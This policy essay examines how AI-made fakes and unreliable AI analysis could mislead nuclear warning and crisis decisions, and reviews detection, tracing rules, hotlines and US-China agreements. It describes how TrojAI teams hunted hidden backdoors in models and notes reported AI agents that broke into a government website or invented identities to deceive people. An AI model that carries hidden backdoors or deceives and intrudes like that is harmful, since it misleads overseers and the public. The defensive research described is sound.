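Analysts depend on their own eyes and on detection software to judge unmarked media. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a 2024 experiment in which nearly 1,300 North Americans tried to tell real media from AI-made media. They were right 51.2% of the time. They did best on video with sound, at 55%, and worst on still images, at 49%. Accuracy dropped further when the speaker used a language they didn't know. This matters in a crisis between states because a fake clip of a rival general giving an order will usually be in the general's language, which analysts who follow that country will understand but ministers who see the clip on television may not.

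Software does better, though less well than its makers' tests tend to suggest. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors did far worse on these than on older research datasets, and the best commercial tool for video was right about 78% of the time. If that tool is equally accurate on real and fake clips, a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would raise a 10% suspicion that a clip is fake to 28%. Both forgers and detectors have improved since 2024, so the exact figure is out of date, but a detector would have to be much more accurate before its result alone could justify ignoring a clip of an order to attack.

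Detectors are useful for sorting. An analyst with forty clips and an hour before a briefing can use one to choose which five to examine first.

### Testing models against deception

Two American research programmes have dealt with attacks on the models themselves. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which studied adversarial examples such as printed patches. Its researchers built a shared test bench called Armory, where engineers can run many known attacks against a model and compare defences. Before GARD, inventors of a defence often tested it only against weak attacks of their own choosing. In 2024 DARPA began handing the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA has since started a successor, SABER, to develop a team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions.

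IARPA, the research arm of the intelligence agencies, studied how to detect backdoors in a programme called TrojAI. Government testers trained large numbers of models, hid a backdoor in some of them, and challenged research teams to identify which. Some teams searched for a small change to the input that would flip a model's answers, since a backdoor may make them unusually easy to flip. Others looked for telltale patterns in the model's internal numbers. The teams could practise on similar models whose backdoors the testers had disclosed, but an agency that buys one very large model has no such set.

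These tests would still not cover the operator who uses the software. Participants in the roundtable summarised by the Federation of American Scientists supported more testing of operators and software together. They described current models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a general certificate of quality would be little use for a warning system. The Federation's own list of policy options calls for tests in realistic conditions that cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation and the gradual loss of accuracy as real conditions diverge from the training data.

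The list also includes "firebreaks" to stop software approved for a minor job from drifting into a major one. The fault-detecting software that Agahi describes shows how this could happen. An agency might approve it as a maintenance tool that spots failing sensors. If an alarm later sounded and the tool reported that the satellite was faulty, the duty officer might dismiss the alarm. The maintenance tool's output would then have determined whether the country was judged to be under attack. Under NORAD's old rule, an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis could count as a sign of attack, so the same tool could also have pushed the assessment the other way. With a firebreak, the agency would need a new review, new tests and fresh permission before anyone used the tool's output to judge an alarm.

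### Tracing a claim before acting on it

The check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship needed no new technology, but it came late. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any rule required officials to look at the underlying intelligence earlier.

Rules have long required American intelligence analysts to describe how good their sources are and to separate information from their own judgement. In October 2024 the Biden White House added a rule that agencies must warn the reader when they circulate intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs". The word "solely" leaves a large gap. The analyst in the ship case supplied a real cargo list and real intercepts, so one could argue that the report did not rest solely on AI. The Trump administration later revoked the executive order behind that policy and ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. According to CNN,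 the military still has no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce.

A label on an analyst's report would be more useful if it marked each sentence that came from a model's inference and named the person, if any, who had opened the documents behind it. A general "AI-assisted" label won't help for long, because analysts will soon use AI for nearly everything they write.

Tracing a report to its original evidence takes time, and secrecy can make it harder. The officer who receives the report may not have clearance to see the original intercept, so someone who does has to be awake and reachable. Tracing also has to establish how old the evidence is. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, as an example of what can happen when forces rely on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying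 intelligence. If outdated geographical data was to blame, as the press has reported, then checking the data's source would not have been enough without also checking its date.

In missile warning, there is no time to trace the source of a report, so the checking has to be built into the equipment. Dual phenomenology provides this check by comparing detections from two kinds of sensor, radar and satellite. If AI merges the two into one display, the check works only if officers can still see the radar and satellite data separately.

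### The offices that watched for foreign influence

An analyst who can't inspect a foreign garrison can sometimes recognise the account that posted a clip of it. Several American offices used to collect information about such accounts. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. That August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down much of the work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The administration accused such offices of policing Americans' speech.

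An anonymous former State Department intelligence official, who may have had a personal stake in the work, told Defense One that the country was "largely flying blind" as a result. The official also said that analysts elsewhere in government notice what their leaders care about, and that some will stop reporting influence campaigns because it won't help their careers, an effect that is harder to reverse.

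The closures probably matter less for missile warning than the complaint implies, because the offices mostly followed campaigns aimed at the public and did not monitor radar. But in a crisis that lasts for days, someone has to recognise within an hour or two that, for example, forty accounts reporting a coup belong to a network that invented a different coup last year. That requires records of earlier campaigns, which an agency can't assemble after the crisis has started.

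### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. By its definition, these are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A US commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, conducted a fail-safe review in the early 1990s, and Congress called for another in the defence law for 2022.

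Isabelle Williams, who wrote the organisation's article, says AI may have undermined some of the assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is used. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many people who run nuclear forces don't understand the models.

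A review of this kind is the only measure here that could reveal how the stages interact. It might find, for example, that two offices rely on the same language model to summarise political reporting, and that a commander treats their agreement as confirmation. A review every decade or so suited missiles and radars that stayed the same for thirty years, but an agency may replace a language model several times between reviews. Reviewers would therefore need the power to look again whenever an important model changed. They would also have to be independent enough to report bad news, which is a lot to expect in some of the nine nuclear-armed states.

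### Hotlines and notices

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teletype and has always carried written messages rather than voice calls, which gives each side time to translate and think. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what they were doing. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, and without the message the launch could have looked like the United States joining the war.

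Voice cloning strengthens the case for sending text over a dedicated, encrypted link, because the recipient doesn't have to judge whether a voice sounds real. Ordinary calls lack this protection. In 2022 several European mayors held video calls with someone they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. CSIS attributes the deception to real-time face-swapping, but German reporters concluded that the impostors had re-cut an old interview. That would, if anything, be more worrying, because it would have taken much less skill.

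In 1987 the two countries agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed around the clock, for routine communication. Through them they give each other at least a day's notice of long-range missile launches. If an officer then detects a launch from the announced place at the announced time, it is consistent with the rival having told the truth. But the notice has to reach that officer. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a research rocket from Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and the alert went all the way to President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew.

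A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that slow human channels are useful because diplomats who take a day to reply give everyone a day to calm down. Military planners mostly see delay as a problem to be reduced. Both can be right, because a day's delay helps in a border dispute, but a reply that slow is useless when a missile is already in flight.

A channel also works only if someone is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Later that year, Isaac Kardon, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), judged that another incident like the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane would be nearly impossible to de-escalate because the two sides' positions on who may fly in that airspace had hardened.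 A hotline cannot resolve that disagreement.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The governments met once, in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes this as an agreement "to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions", which is much stronger than the wording the White House published. Under the published wording, a president could still launch on an AI system's recommendation, because a human would be making the decision. Messmer proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, having their leaders make the commitment individually.

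In late 2025, a large majority of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes show that the two largest nuclear powers don't want other states writing the rules. The United States had already promised unilaterally not to let machines launch missiles, so its vote doesn't show that it wants to.

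Talks between Washington and Beijing had to start again under Donald Trump. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced an agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI after his visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to American press reports cited by The Wire China, the planned topics for that summit were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. None of these topics concerns one government deceiving the other's warning system.

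The two sides got further in September, when Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The White House described the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, but used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in place of "AI".

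Neither text defines an incident. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, but the article's cases involve AI agents that broke into a government website or invented identities to fool people. A channel designed for such cases might have no one assigned to help an officer who asks whether a video of a general is real. The military memorandum could matter more for warning if the two sides sign it. Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), called the Chinese statement "light on details". It also quoted a Chinese analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw the military contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

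Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave several versions of the agreement. In the broadest, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Most of what armed forces use AI for falls under the first version but not the second.

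Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi did call in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control, so the two accounts are at least compatible. Trump opposed global regulation of the technology at the same meeting.

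### A human with bad information

Even if both governments put in writing, and kept, the promise to leave the launch decision under full human control, the leader in the earlier worked example would still launch. A forger had convinced that leader that an attack was 91% likely when the true figure was 50%. The promise would ensure that a human compares the probability with the threshold for launching, but it would not make the probability more accurate.

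Humans were in control throughout the Chinese ship incident too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that it is unclear what human control would mean in practice once events move so fast that leaders have to rely on AI.

White House rules issued in October 2024 went a little further, barring agencies from taking humans out of steps critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the rule also covers the interpretation of warnings before the president decides. But people at every step can still pass along the same false report if each trusts the person before them.

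A promise of human control is still worth having. It rules out automated retaliation that a third party could trigger by fooling sensors alone, and it lets an officer judge an alarm to be false, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. But a rival can't verify the promise, because an inspector who watched an officer press a button would not know whether the officer had thought about it first.

### A channel for suspected fakes in South Asia

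India and Pakistan have a working hotline between their directors of military operations, who used it to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025, but they have no procedure for asking each other about a suspected fake. In Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, Adan Mirza, a doctoral researcher in Islamabad, proposes one, with joint fact-checking and shared technical standards. Mirza reports that after the strike on Nur Khan air base, people circulated a fake audio message in which a senior Pakistani commander declared a nuclear alert. An Indian officer who heard it would have had good reason to want to check with Pakistan whether it was real.

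Such a channel could settle some questions quickly. If India wanted to know whether General Munir was under arrest, he could come to the phone and answer questions that a recording couldn't. The channel would be much less help in checking a picture of a wrecked airbase, because Pakistan would not want to tell India what its missiles had hit. And a government preparing a real attack would call genuine footage fake. An officer should therefore weigh an answer over the channel like any other signal.

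Mirza also suggests that the two countries share a version of Vastav AI, an Indian program for detecting deepfakes. This looks like a mistake, because a forger who has the detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes, just as Geist's hiders test their camouflage against a recognition model. It would be safer to exchange the suspect files and let each side check them with its own tools.

The proposal to involve an outside body is more promising. Mirza names the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both countries belong to. In May 2025 the agency took days to say that it knew of no radiation leak in Pakistan. An advance arrangement, with a named official on each side and agreed wording, might cut that to hours. Mirza's other main proposal, unofficial talks among academics and engineers from both countries, may be easier to start with because the governments trust each other so little.

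### Why states won't give up deception

A general ban on deceiving rivals would fail. Armed forces regard deception as an ordinary part of war, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. The states that feel weakest have the most to lose from a ban. Pakistan's launchers, for example, are safe only as long as India can't find them, and if they became easy to find, both countries would have more reason to shoot first. RAND, meanwhile, is advising the American military to find more uses for AI in deception, and Chinese officers are practising with decoy guns in the Gobi. Nobody could verify a ban either, because successful deception goes undetected.

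Narrower limits have worked, or at least lasted. In the arms control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to verify the other's compliance, and not to conceal anything in ways that would impede verification. The agreements did not restrict other concealment. New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian nuclear forces, contained a similar clause, which lapsed with the treaty in February 2026.

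An older agreement, from 1971, is even closer to the present problem. The two governments agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in a way that could lead to nuclear war. The agreement does not require either side to give up deception, but it gives an officer who suspects a forged alarm a reason to report it to the other capital, and gives a government that hasn't forged anything a chance to say so before its rival reacts. Its terms do not depend on the technology of 1971, and poisoned data or a hijacked sensor feed would fit the wording well enough. The United States and China have no equivalent, and the memorandum that their militaries promised in September would be an obvious place to put one.
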